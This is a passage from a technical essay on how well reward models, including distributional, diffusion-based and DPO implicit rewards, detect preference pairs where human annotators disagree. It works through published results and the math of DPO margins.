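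During training, the formula also allows the two scores to be correlated, by an amount that depends on the share of ties. The detector ignores this correlation and ranks pairs by

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted means and standard deviations. A low value marks a pair as contested. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ using 500 other examples. Since the rule includes the margin, its results don't show what the spread could do alone.

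The second model is a classifier that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. It needs ratings of individual responses, so it works only on HelpSteer2. The researchers measured how divisive a response is by the joint probability of the two extreme ratings, 1 and 5. For single-score models, they treated a small margin as the sign of disagreement. Here "contested" means annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

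| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, divergence AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, divergence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression on ratings, aggregated | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression on ratings, all | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Gaussian, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
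| Gaussian, all five labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The two new models predict which response people prefer about as accurately as the single-score models. They are better at finding contested pairs, but still not reliable on any one pair. An AUROC of 0.615 means that a contested pair ranks above an agreed one only 61.5% of the time.

A rough calculation illustrates this for a developer with time to review a tenth of the data, assuming that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for contested pairs and for all others. On MultiPref, the Gaussian model would raise the share of contested pairs among those reviewed from 11% to about 20%. On HelpSteer2, the classifier would raise it from 15% to about 30%. The developer would still miss about four-fifths of the contested pairs in both datasets.

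The test sets are also small. If contested pairs are as common in them as in the full data, the MultiPref test set has about 55 and the HelpSteer2 test set about 75. Each AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. The AUROC of 0.615 is probably better than chance, but the difference between 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 is too small to distinguish from noise. Even the classifier's lead over the Gaussian model could be partly due to chance.

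### Reading the margin the other way

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 0.16 over baselines that score below 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 still carries information, because reversing the ranking brings it above 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model trained on all the MultiPref votes scored 0.438 with small margins as the sign of disagreement, and would score 0.562 with large margins as the sign instead.

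Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a public reward model that gives one score per response, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, which becomes 0.600 after reversal. That is well within sampling error of the distributional model's 0.615, even though Nemotron learned from aggregated labels and from a different dataset. Nemotron is much larger than the 8-billion-parameter models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But a developer who already had Nemotron would have gained almost nothing on this test by training a distributional model.

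Choosing the direction after seeing the test results would be unfair, but it could have been chosen beforehand using the 500 examples that set $\lambda$, since the distributional models' rule was tuned on those examples. Reversing the direction helps much less on HelpSteer2, where the best single-score model only rises to 0.519.

Contested pairs may have larger margins than the comparison group simply because that group includes pairs that most annotators called a tie, which would add many small margins. Zhang and colleagues describe the group only as "high-agreement preferences", and their appendix doesn't define it further. But elsewhere they treat agreed preferences and agreed ties as separate groups, which suggests that they left the ties out of this comparison.

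The average margins are some evidence that the reported AUROC of 0.488 includes agreed ties. The regression model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings scored the responses in the most contested pairs 1.34 points apart on average, which is less than for agreed preferences but more than for agreed ties. Without the ties, contested pairs would have the smaller margins on average, and one would expect an AUROC above 0.5. This isn't proof, since AUROC depends on the whole distribution of margins and not just the average.

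Reversing the margin ranking might help a developer separate contested pairs from ties, but not from agreed preferences. For example, suppose a third of the comparison pairs are ties and the rest are agreed preferences. If contested pairs have larger margins than ties 80% of the time, but their margins are distributed like those of agreed preferences, the AUROC would be 0.4, the same as Nemotron's. The distributional models may also separate contested pairs from ties better than from agreed preferences. Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations, so anyone could compute one AUROC against ties and another against agreed preferences.

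The training labels also complicate the comparison. The Gaussian model trained only on choices scored 0.549 on MultiPref, slightly below the reversed Bradley-Terry margin. Its accuracy of 53.3% suggests that it trained badly, so this is a weak test of whether predicting a distribution helps. The Gaussian model clearly beat the reversed margin from a Bradley-Terry model of the same size only when it also learned from ties and preference strength. A single-score model trained on the same labels would have shown how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from predicting a distribution.

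The classifier's result is the strongest evidence for distributions. Its 0.648 is well above any reversed margin on HelpSteer2, although the regression models had the same ratings to learn from. The regression models' scores may still contain more information about disagreement than their margins do. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with an average of $m$ can have a variance of at most $(5-m)(m-1)$, which is 4 when the average is 3 but only 1.75 when it is 4.5. Ratings can therefore vary more for responses with middling scores, and a detector that used each response's score, rather than the difference between two scores, might detect some of this disagreement.

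### What the classifier flags in a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the classifier to clean up a benchmark. In many chat benchmarks, a language model judges which of two responses is better. The judge they tested picked a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, and in 76.0% of the most contested pairs. A judge's ties are therefore not much use for detecting disagreement. A benchmark that relies on such a judge can also penalise a model for taking one side of a question on which people differ.

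WildBench is a benchmark of this type, with prompts from real users. The researchers ran the classifier on the responses of the five highest-rated models, averaged the results for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts that scored as most divisive, the top 5%. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the response that complied every time. Another eight were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user for clarification, and it lost in five of the six.

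This is a practical way to find prompts where a benchmark rewards one policy over another. It is weaker evidence that the classifier finds human disagreement, because the researchers checked the prompts by reading them rather than by collecting new votes. They also don't say how common refusals are in the rest of WildBench, so it is hard to tell how much more common they are among the prompts the classifier picked.

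The three most divisive prompts were a request to describe a person in a linked photo, a request for a violent and flirtatious fight scene, and an integral that had to be read from a linked image. On the integral, one model answered as though it could see the image, and another asked the user to type out the problem. Choosing between those two responses seems to depend more on which model made a mistake than on what people prefer.

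One of the three prompts scored as least divisive came from a 20-year-old who hated their university course and was afraid to tell their strict father. People could easily disagree about how much weight the father's wishes should have, but the two responses quoted in the paper both encourage the student to follow their own interests. The low score may be accurate for those responses and still miss the disagreement over the question. A detector that scores responses can't find a conflict that appears in none of them, and the Meta team's survey found that models seldom write the traditional side of such questions unprompted.

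### Diffusion reward models and human ratings

Wang and colleagues published a more flexible alternative to the single-peaked Gaussian head in September 2026. Their *Diffusion Reward Models* borrow a method from image generation. Training takes a real rating $r_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating remains after noise is added. A small network takes the noisy rating and a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and response as input, and learns to predict the noise. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this produces 32 scores that approximate a distribution, which can have any shape.

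The main version was trained on 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, the same collection that Dorka's quantile model used. About 240,000 of them come from UltraFeedback, the largest source, whose ratings were generated by an AI model. It was far from certain that a model trained this way would reproduce disagreement among people.

Wang and colleagues compared its scores with HelpSteer2's individual ratings, using three measures of the distance between two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of rating points by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) and L1 distances depend only on how much probability is on the wrong ratings, and not on how far away those ratings are. One baseline, the global prior, predicts the same distribution for every response, taken from the ratings as a whole. Another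 is a single normal distribution for all responses. Lower numbers are better:

| Attribute | Prediction | Wasserstein | JS | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Global prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness | Global normal distribution | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Global prior | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
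| Correctness | Global normal distribution | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model fits the human ratings best on all three measures. For correctness, the global prior, which ignores the response, fits them better than the diffusion model on two of the three.

Even where the diffusion model beats the global prior, the result doesn't show that it predicts the spread correctly. If every annotator gives a response the top rating, a model that predicts high scores will be closer to the human ratings than the global prior, whether or not it can predict disagreement. A better baseline would combine the model's average predicted score for each response with one fixed spread for all responses. If the diffusion model beat that baseline, the improvement would have to come from its varying spread. The published baselines don't include this comparison.

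A second analysis addresses the question more directly. The researchers sorted the model's scores into HelpSteer2's rating categories and checked whether they fell into separate clusters. For helpfulness, the scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by at least two points, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%.

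This trend is in the right direction and similar for both attributes. But clusters also appeared in more than a third of the cases where people roughly agreed, and were absent from more than a third of the cases where they were polarised. Using the presence of clusters to tell those two groups apart gives an AUROC of about 0.63 for helpfulness. That is close to Zhang and colleagues' results, although the two tests compare different groups and this one uses single responses instead of pairs.

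The clusters may also depend on a sampling setting. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the response and once without it, and by default multiplies the difference between the two predictions by seven. A factor of one would draw scores from the distribution that the network learned. Wang and colleagues use seven because it ranks responses better, scoring 65.6 on RewardBench 2 compared with 57.6 for a factor of one. But the larger factor changes the shape of the distribution, so it could create or remove peaks. Repeating the cluster analysis with a factor of one would show whether the trend depends on this setting.

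The same scores are informative on questions where people's preferences are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues used the model to choose the best of several answers to maths problems. Dropping the 30% of problems on which the runner-up's scores most often beat the winner's raised accuracy from 50.8% to 57.0%. Overlap between scores can therefore help developers decide when to trust a reward model. But whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's values, so the overlap here probably reflects the model's uncertainty about which answer is correct. A developer who saw the same overlap on a question about euthanasia would not know whether it reflected the model's uncertainty or disagreement between people.

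### Twenty-five annotators per item

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected much denser annotations in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their Infinity-Chat dataset contains 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. For a small subset, they gathered 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each response or comparing each pair. With 25 votes, the standard error on a 60-40 split is about 10 percentage points, compared with 24 for four votes.

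They found that language models, reward models and language-model judges match human ratings less closely on responses that divide annotators, even when overall quality is similar. If that holds generally, a single reward score is least reliable when annotators disagree, which is when a developer would most want to know about the disagreement.

Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect model. The average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.1 if their standard deviation is 0.5, but 0.3 if it is 1.5, so contested responses give a noisier target. There is also less real variation to predict when responses are similar in quality. The finding concerns how well scores match people's ratings, not whether the predicted spread is wider on contested items. A model could predict the average badly and still identify which responses divide people, or the reverse.

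Infinity-Chat would be a good dataset for testing predicted spreads because its labels are much less noisy. However, the test would mostly cover disagreements about taste, since creative writing makes up 58% of the requests and one of Jiang and colleagues' main examples is a request for a metaphor about time.

### Values or style

The argument for keeping an explicit reward model is about value-laden questions, but none of these experiments reports results for them separately. A limited search found no test of whether a reward model's spread matches human disagreement on such questions. The nearest work is *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), which studies language models as answer generators, judges and debaters in cases where people disagree, but does not study the spread of a reward model.

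Many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are about style, so a detector trained on general chat could do quite well without learning anything about values. If style explained 80% of the contested pairs, a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 on the style pairs and 0.5 on the rest would score 0.62 overall. Zhang and colleagues found about the same AUROC on MultiPref, but they don't break their results down by cause.

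The WildBench exercise is some evidence against this worry, since 21 of the 50 flagged prompts involved refusals, which often reflect a view about what a model should help with. But refusals are also easy to recognise from their first few words, and a classifier that has learned to spot them may be no better at finding disagreement between two polite, helpful answers to a question about religion.

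An easy first check would be to compare the spread with the difference in length between the two responses, since measuring length doesn't require a reward model. If length difference alone reached an AUROC of 0.6 on MultiPref, the distributional model would have added very little.

The Community Alignment dataset would allow a more direct test because it has larger groups of annotators and includes their written explanations. Researchers could use a distributional model already trained on MultiPref to measure how well its predicted spread, the absolute size of its margin, and the difference in response length each identify the pairs annotators disagree on. They could then repeat this separately for pairs where the explanations mention morals, religion or politics, and for pairs where they mention length or layout. If spread did better than the other two measures only on the length and layout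 pairs, it would be detecting stylistic disagreement.

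## What a DPO reward shows on its own

None of those tests scored a DPO-trained model, so they leave open the third premise of the argument for keeping an explicit reward model, that DPO rewards cannot reveal disagreement as well. Ordinary DPO and ordinary explicit reward models both give each response a single reward, with no spread to inspect. We can still test whether implicit rewards are worse at revealing disagreement by comparing the two models' margins, the differences in reward between the two responses in a pair.

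### The margin that DPO aims for

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response in a pair. If the training data include every vote, or a soft label that records $p$, the average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the margin. The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$, which gives

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

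DPO and an explicit Bradley-Terry model both target the log-odds of the vote share. DPO's missing spread therefore comes from giving each response a single score, not from the reward being implicit.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes conservative DPO, the soft-label version of DPO, as making updates proportional to the gap between the vote share and the predicted probability, so training on a pair stops when the two match. In ordinary DPO with one winner per pair, updates are proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and 1, which never reaches zero. Unanimous votes and majority-only labels therefore have no finite best margin. The margin the model ends up with depends on how long training ran, the learning rate, and how well the network can tell the pair from similar ones. The same is true of an explicit reward model trained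 on the same labels.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single rater or release only aggregated labels, and warns against treating one person's recorded choice as though everyone would make it. A single vote pushes the margin up without limit, even if only 60% of people would agree with it. If the network can't fit each pair separately, opposing votes on similar pairs hold the margin back, and it may then settle near the vote share for the whole group of similar pairs.

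Soft labels don't guarantee that the margin shows how the votes split, either. The method that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* recommends multiplies the margin inside the loss by $2p-1$. For a 60-40 pair, $p$ is 0.6 and the multiplier is 0.2, which weakens the pair's influence, but the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows. A developer might accept this because matching the vote shares may not produce the best text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO fitted the data accurately but made a low-reward action the most likely one. So a developer may have to choose between a loss that makes the margins informative and one that makes the responses better.

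The target also assumes that the model can fit each pair independently of the others. But one set of scores often can't match several vote shares at once, and DPO's ranking of two responses can depend on how often a third appears in the data, as in the earlier example of the specialised, general and brief answers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, the ranking flips when annotators choose more randomly, even though each type of user still wants the same thing. A margin of 0.41 is therefore weaker evidence of a 60-40 vote when the same responses also appear in many other comparisons. Explicit Bradley-Terry models have the same limitation.

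### Generated text looks more decided than the voters

A developer might try to skip the rewards, sample many responses from the DPO-trained model, and count how often each view appears. This is misleading even if training worked perfectly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that the ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

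With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 60-40 vote multiplies the reference model's odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model was equally likely to write either response, the trained model would write the majority's choice 98% of the time. The table shows how much the multiplier depends on $\beta$:

| Vote | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
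| 60–40 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 75–25 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |

The trained model's probabilities also depend on the reference model. In the invented example from the first section, response B had a log probability of −38 under the reference model and response A had −42, so B was about 55 times as likely. Training on a 60-40 vote for A would make the two almost equally likely, with the model writing A 51% of the time. The same vote can therefore look like near-consensus or an even split, depending on the reference model. The margin corrects for this by dividing by the reference model's probabilities, so the developer has to keep the reference model.

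The theorem also covers perfect RLHF with an explicit reward model, so DPO isn't unusual in producing text that looks more one-sided than the voters' preferences.

Real models fall far short of the ideal. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often several models gave the annotators' preferred response a higher probability than the alternative. With perfect training at a typical $\beta$, Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, would have done this on about 99% of pairs. It did so on 42%, or 54% after a correction for length. The researchers also found that DPO rarely reverses the order of two responses when the reference model ranks them incorrectly.

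These figures compare raw probabilities rather than implicit rewards. Training can make the preferred response much more probable than it was but still less probable than its rival, so the margin can rank the pair correctly even when the raw probabilities don't. The result is another reason not to infer votes from generated text, but it isn't evidence against the margin.

### Comparing rewards across prompts

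Implicit rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, because they leave out the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ from DPO's derivation. That term is a kind of average reward over the reference model's possible responses, weighted heavily towards high-reward ones. The implicit reward therefore measures a response relative to other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose two prompts each have only two possible responses, which are equally likely under the reference model. The true rewards are 1 and 0 on the first prompt, and 5 and 4 on the second. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.93 on both prompts. A developer therefore couldn't use the implicit rewards to find prompts where people dislike every available response.

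A response's implicit reward also can't exceed $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, because its probability can't exceed 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-word answer with a reference log probability of −2 can reach at most 0.2, while a long answer with a reference log probability of −200 could reach 20. A high implicit reward may therefore partly reflect that the response is long or unusual.

Explicit models don't entirely avoid the problem, since Bradley-Terry training lets each prompt's rewards shift by a constant. Models trained on ratings of individual responses do avoid it, because a rating of 4 is meant to represent the same quality on every prompt. On held-out chat data, Razin and colleagues found that the average gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt was 1.01 standard deviations of all the rewards for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. This suggests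 that differences between prompts account for more of the variation in implicit rewards.

DPO margins can in principle be compared across prompts, because the term that depends only on the prompt cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) relies on this when it ranks pairs by DPO margin to choose which ones to annotate. To justify reading the margin as uncertainty, it cites a 2022 finding that preference models' accuracy at a given margin roughly follows the logistic function. But those were explicit preference models, so the finding doesn't show that DPO margins are equally well calibrated.

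More recent work still treats the margin as a forecast of votes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts the margin $m$ to a measure of agreement between the model and an annotator, which is $\tanh(m/2)$ for a vote that matches the model's ranking and $-\tanh(m/2)$ for a vote against it. At a margin of 0.41, a matching vote gets 0.2, which is the majority's lead in a 60-40 vote. This measure is only as accurate as the margin, and real margins can be far too large.

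### Margins on near-ties

A small DPO margin can mark an evenly split vote only if DPO produces small margins on new pairs where neither response is clearly better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested something close to this on machine translation. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automated measure of quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tie.

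One model learned from the clear pairs only, and another from clear pairs and ties together, both with DPO. A third learned from clear pairs and ties with DPO-RK, a variant that includes the probability of a tie in its loss. The table shows results on held-out pairs with $\beta$ at 0.1. Margins are given as means and standard deviations. The last two columns give the share of pairs classified correctly by a fixed rule that counts a margin between about −0.85 and 0.85 as a tie.

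| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, ties | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear pairs and ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The average margin on ties is close to zero in every row, but margins on individual pairs can be far from zero. For the model trained only on clear pairs, the standard deviation is 13.2, and a margin of 13 means a predicted probability above 99.999%. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that this model gave most ties a probability close to 0 or 1, which a developer would have read as a near-unanimous vote.

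Adding ties to the training data helped a lot, even though ordinary DPO still received a nominal winner for each tie. It also made the translations worse with ordinary DPO, but not with DPO-RK. Developers have often removed close pairs instead, because that gives better text. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before running DPO. Such filtering removes the examples that would teach a model to output a small margin.

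The experiment used no human votes on the translations, so it concerns how close they are in quality as measured by BLEURT. A pair that divides people over values might get a small margin, or a large one if the training data happened to favour one side.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

So far the explicit and implicit margins have had the same target, but a network has to learn that target from limited data, and the two kinds of reward may learn it differently. An early comparison came from Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their accuracies over the three training sets:

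| Base model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On familiar data, the explicit model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of individual comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, by about three points on average and seven at most. Lin and colleagues also tested two changes separately with the smallest model. After training on Reddit posts, they tested it on news articles in one case and on responses written by a different language model in the other. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases.

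The smallest model was an exception when trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its implicit reward was slightly more accurate on two of the five other datasets. The three-point gap is also modest, and these are small models from 2024.

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues tested a popular explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must both judge good responses and write them. Their test puzzle was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is harder than checking whether a given route does so. The implicit reward picked out valid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, although the language model behind it never wrote a valid route.

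That result is encouraging for using DPO rewards as a diagnostic. Language models seldom write traditional or security-minded answers, but a DPO reward might be able to score such answers if people wrote them.

### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues' own explanation starts from a single training step. The model sees a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and they ask how this changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$. To keep the mathematics tractable, they hold the network's internal representations $h$ fixed. The change in an explicit model's reward is then proportional to

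$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-}\big\rangle,$$

which is large when the representation of $\bar y$ points in the same direction as that of the chosen response and away from that of the rejected one. These representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward along with it.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 40% of the time, "certainly" 20%, "no" 30% and "nope" 10%, and is then trained on one pair in which "yes" beat "no". This raises the network's raw score for "yes" and lowers its score for "no", say by one unit each, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The new probabilities, in the same order, are about 73%, 13%, 7% and 7%. "Certainly" and "nope" have both lost a third of their probability, so their implicit rewards are equal and don't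 show which is better, even though the model has learned that "yes" is better than "no".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-word responses. If two words never appeared as responses in training, the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance, however long training runs. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if its representations are good enough.

For longer responses, the change in implicit reward is the sum of contributions from each pair of a word in the new response $\bar y$ and a word in the training responses. The contribution is usually positive when $\bar y$ uses the same word as the chosen response in a similar context, but it can be negative when $\bar y$ uses a different word that would have fitted equally well. Paraphrases contain many such words, so training on a response can lower a paraphrase's reward.

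This happened in a simple experiment where the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses agreed while the rejected ones disagreed. Four small language models, with three random seeds each, learned to rank the original responses perfectly with both explicit and implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues then replaced the responses with new wordings, such as "certainly" for "yes" and "nope" for "no". The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

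The main experiments used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, again with three seeds each. One set of reward models learned from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another from RewardMATH, a set of maths answers. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French and Spanish to change their wording but not their meaning. The tests for the models trained on maths used a different set of maths problems instead.

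| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest evidence for the theory. The implicit rewards were nearly perfect on the maths data they were trained on but no better than guessing on similar problems from another source, while the explicit models' accuracy did not drop.

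The UltraFeedback rows are less clear. Implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrases and translations, but they were already much less accurate on the original wording. The change lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test set differs from the training data mainly in wording, which would also explain the gap on the original wording. This is plausible, but the table alone doesn't establish it. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the same dataset, 2.7 points with Gemma 2B and none with Mistral 7B, possibly because they tuned the settings for DPO separately.

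When the subject changed, implicit rewards did as well as explicit models or better. After training on chat, they were almost ten points more accurate on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Explicit models therefore don't generalise better in every way, and a developer can't assume that value-laden questions are more like the paraphrases than like the change of subject.

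All these figures measure how often a reward picks the preferred response, and an AI model chose the preferred responses in UltraFeedback. Even with human labels, accuracy provides little information about contested pairs. If 60% of people prefer the first response, a model that predicts the vote share perfectly will still match only 60% of individual votes.

### What this could do to a disagreement probe

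Nobody seems to have measured how sensitivity to wording affects the detection of disagreement, so the following is an inference. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two responses to a question about euthanasia, one in favour and one against, however the two are phrased. A good probe would give a margin near 0.41 for every phrasing. A DPO-trained model might give 0.4 for one wording of the first response and 1.4 for another, because the second wording shares more words with responses that won in training. These margins correspond to vote shares of 60% and 80%. Used as a probe, the model would flag the first version as contested but not the second, though the views are the same.

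The harm would be worst for positions that training rarely covered, since the training data would include few of the ways people express them. Nearly all the errors in the agreement experiment went in one direction, so a probe could assign high confidence to wrong answers across a whole group of related phrasings.

Some sensitivity to wording is legitimate, because annotators often disagree over style. But an implicit reward may also change with the choice between two synonyms that no annotator would care about.

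A developer could easily check this by paraphrasing both responses in a few hundred pairs, confirming with a small sample of annotators that the votes stay about the same, and comparing how much the explicit and implicit margins move. The effect would hardly matter if the implicit margins moved by a few tenths, but if they often changed sign, a single DPO margin would be of little use for finding contested pairs.

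### The missing test on contested pairs

A brief search found no study that scores a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards on contested pairs that each have labels from several annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested only explicit reward models.

The nearest result is in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), which tracked DPO margins during training. The margin rose on examples where the chosen response reflected a majority preference, but stayed negative and kept falling on examples where it reflected a minority preference. The paper concludes that DPO struggles to learn minority preferences. But if the majority and minority labelled the same pair, no single-score model can give both sides a positive margin, since a margin of 0.41 for one side is −0.41 for the other. The result shows that DPO learns to favour the majority, but not whether margins are smaller on pairs where the minority is large,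 which a diagnostic would need.

Existing data are enough to test directly whether DPO margins identify disagreement. Starting from the same language model, a researcher could train a DPO policy and an explicit Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, once with every vote and once with majority labels. They could then calculate each margin's divergence AUROC on Zhang and colleagues' held-out pairs, choosing beforehand whether small or large margins indicate disagreement. Since the two models have the same target, the DPO margin will probably do about as badly as the explicit one, which was close to chance whichever choice was made. Extra sensitivity to wording could make the DPO margin somewhat worse.

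If the explicit model clearly did better, that would be evidence for keeping a separate reward model. If the two tied, any lead that Zhang and colleagues' distributional models have over DPO would have to come from the labels, the predicted distribution, or both.

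## Ways to get a spread out of DPO training

An ordinary DPO margin may be a poor sign of disagreement, but a developer can get a spread by changing the DPO loss or running DPO several times. The third premise of the argument has to hold for these versions too. DPO losses that take their uncertainty from a separately trained reward model don't help, since the developer still has to keep that model.

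### A dispersion index for each prompt

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, start from the observation that people agree more on some prompts than on others. Nearly everyone accepts the same answer to a sum, but not to a question about the best American city to live in. To build this into DPO, they use a model of rankings that Colin Mallows published in 1957. It assumes a central ranking $\mu_0$ of the possible responses, and any other ranking $\mu$ becomes less likely the further it is from the centre:

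$$P(\mu) \propto \phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}.$$

The distance $d$ can be the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The dispersion $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. With three responses and $\phi = 0.5$, 38% of people hold the central ranking and 5% hold its exact reverse. At $\phi = 0.9$ the figures are 19% and 14%, so people hardly share a view.

Each prompt gets its own dispersion $\phi(x)$. In the version closest to ordinary DPO, which measures distance by squared differences in rank, the dispersion multiplies the margin $m$ inside the loss:

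$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x)\,m\big), \qquad c(x) = -2\log\phi(x).$$

Ordinary DPO has $c = 1$ for every prompt. As a prompt's dispersion rises, $c$ falls towards zero and votes on that prompt have less influence on training.

The votes on a pair can't determine $c$. If they split 60 to 40, the loss is lowest when $c$ times the margin is 0.41, so a $c$ of 0.7 with a margin of 0.58 fits as well as a $c$ of 1.3 with a margin of 0.31. The Gaussian head's scale has the same problem. So a developer has to multiply a MallowsPO margin by $c$ before reading it as a forecast of votes.

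Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the index without the votes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy $H$ of these probabilities is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and reaches its maximum, $\log k$, when all $k$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. The estimate averages this entropy along both responses in a pair:

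$$\hat c(x) = -\phi^{*}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{2N\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\Big[H(Y_{i+1}\mid y^w_i)+H(Y_{i+1}\mid y^l_i)\Big]\right).$$

Here $y^w_i$ and $y^l_i$ are the $i$-th tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, $N$ is the length of the longer one, and the constant $\phi^{*}$ makes the average estimate over the dataset equal to 1. A low value means the prompt has high dispersion. The calculation needs no new model or extra labels.

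The entropy comes from the model before preference training, so the index isn't really a product of DPO. The formula also treats the two responses alike. The index would be the same if every annotator had voted the other way, or if a unanimous vote had been evenly split. It can reflect disagreement only if a model's uncertainty about the next word correlates with people's disagreement about responses.

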